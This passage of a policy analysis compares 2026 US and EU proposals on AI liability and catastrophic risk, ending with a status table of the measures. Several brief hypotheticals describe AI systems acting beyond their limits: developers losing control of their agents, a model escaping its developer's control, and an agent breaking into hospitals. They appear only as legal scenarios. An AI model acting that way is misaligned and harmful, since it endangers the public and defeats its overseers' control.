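Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the draft would help third parties sue developers over harm caused by their agents. This could help a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with the developer and may have suffered only financial loss. Senator Maria Cantwell released a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks the same day, according to Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On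 AI Harms*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Cantwell's framework would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, including any loss of control over their agents.

### A duty of care judged before release

The Senate negotiations in September came closest to reviving SB 1047's approach at the federal level. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and a developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

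Under the proposal described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

The proposal would have changed who benefits when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under SB 1047, a disputed release would have gone ahead because the Attorney General had to prove that the developer was careless. If the developer had to prove to the commerce secretary that it had been careful, the secretary could stop a release when unable to tell whether the risk was 0.02% or 4%.

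If a federal court reviewed the decision afresh, the judge would have to choose between the experts. But if the court asked only whether the official had a reasonable basis for the decision, it could uphold either choice, because a credible expert supported each estimate. The official, not the court, would then effectively decide how dangerous the model was.

The talks soon ran into disagreements over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, and over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In November he still hoped the parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select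 committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

In the Senate talks, both parties were at least willing to discuss a duty of care, which offers some support for the idea that legislators can agree on one without agreeing on the size of the risk. But the term "duty of care" did not settle who would test the models or who could stop a release, and senators who disagree about the danger have good reason to disagree about those powers.

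In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a more detailed proposal in the House, the 269-page draft that would have had auditors assess developers' frameworks. It defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" sets a minimum probability. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that developers would have to publish plans for dealing with these risks and follow them. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost more than the $20 million in the SB 1047 example.

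Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Crowell & Moring explain that it would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development or use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". An official would judge the danger, and the word "imminent" suggests that a small chance of a future disaster would not be enough to justify an order.

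Under Anthropic's draft bill, which it began sharing with members of Congress in October, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that very serious harm was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, and be caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no other federal agency could suspend the model.

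In 2024 Anthropic wanted developers to decide what their protocols contained, but its new draft would require them to test for serious risks and submit to outside evaluation. This fits its earlier estimate that more prescriptive rules might make sense within two to three years. The company also has a practical reason to want a judge involved. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the federal government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

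The judge would have to deal with the experts' disagreement directly, and probably quickly, as in a suit over imminent risk under SB 1047. An agent that had already broken into several hospitals would be an easier case than a new model whose danger had only been forecast.

### Would federal law end negligence claims?

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law, which matters for reasonable care because negligence is mostly state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

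The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft preserved laws of general application. A state could not have enforced a statute like SB 1047 during that time, but an injured person could probably still have sued for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone.

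The FRONTIER Act is more limited. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A general duty of reasonable care doesn't clearly fall under any of these, although a developer could argue that the duty would in practice require more audits. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to override only weaker state laws. States could then pass stricter ones, but courts might have to decide whether an open-ended duty was more protective than a federal list of tests.

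*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was by then considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The dispute over state laws also continued outside Congress, at a panel on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that developers need consistent requirements in all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Neither was arguing about the probability of a catastrophe, but Fiefia's objection resembles the case for a flexible standard, since a state that can't change its law for three years may be left with precautions that no longer suit the models.

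### Did lawmakers cite the disagreement over risk?

In public, the bills' sponsors have mostly talked about harm to children, hacking or the need for oversight. They have seldom cited disagreement among experts as a reason for choosing one kind of law over another. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". That remark explains why he wanted a limited bill, but not why the bill should use a duty of care.

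Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that he called it insane to keep building a technology that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we cannot control". He treats these experts' warnings as reason enough to stop, even though other experts disagree. The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. That agency would then have to make the judgment about disputed risks that SB 1047 left to courts.

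Wiener won a seat in Congress in November. His published agenda includes federal safety requirements, independently verified standards and fines for breaking them, according to Crowell & Moring. Those proposals would leave more decisions about risk to regulators and auditors than SB 1047 would have.

### Europe's choice

The European Union has moved away from fault-based liability for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept each country's rules on fault but made them easier to use. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of lawmakers agreeing on it.

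The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

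A court applying the directive must still decide how much safety people can expect from a model that a criminal might misuse, though it does not have to calculate what another month of tests would have cost or how much risk they would have removed. A developer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but experts could disagree about that too. The directive also does not cover pure financial loss, so it would not help the owner of the empty hotel.

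### Where the measures stood in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Duty | Who judges, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | The developer chooses its precautions; a court can penalise violations |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Mainly disclosure; no ban on "unreasonable risk" | Much as in California |
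| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Disclosure and independent audits | Auditors, at regular reviews |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Apparently not enacted | Publish reports; avoid intentional or reckless harm | A court, after harm |
| California SB 813 | Signed without a safe harbour | Voluntary certification | A private body in advance; courts keep the question of liability |
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Avoid defective designs and give warnings | A court, after harm |
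| AI Agent Accountability Act | Not passed | Reasonable safeguards against hacking | A court, usually after harm |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Liability for harm by AI agents | A court, after harm |
| Blackburn's draft | Not passed | Care to prevent foreseeable harm, plus strict liability | A court after harm; federal evaluators in advance |
| Senate duty of care | Talks stalled | Reasonable steps against catastrophe | The commerce secretary in advance, then a court |
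| FRONTIER Act | Sponsor rewriting it | Safety assessments, audits and incident reports | Auditors and the commerce secretary, in advance |
| Anthropic's draft | Not enacted | Testing, disclosure and outside evaluation | A federal judge, before a catastrophe |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Existing national duties, with easier proof | A court, after harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Avoid defects, whatever the care taken | A court, after harm |

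The American bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.
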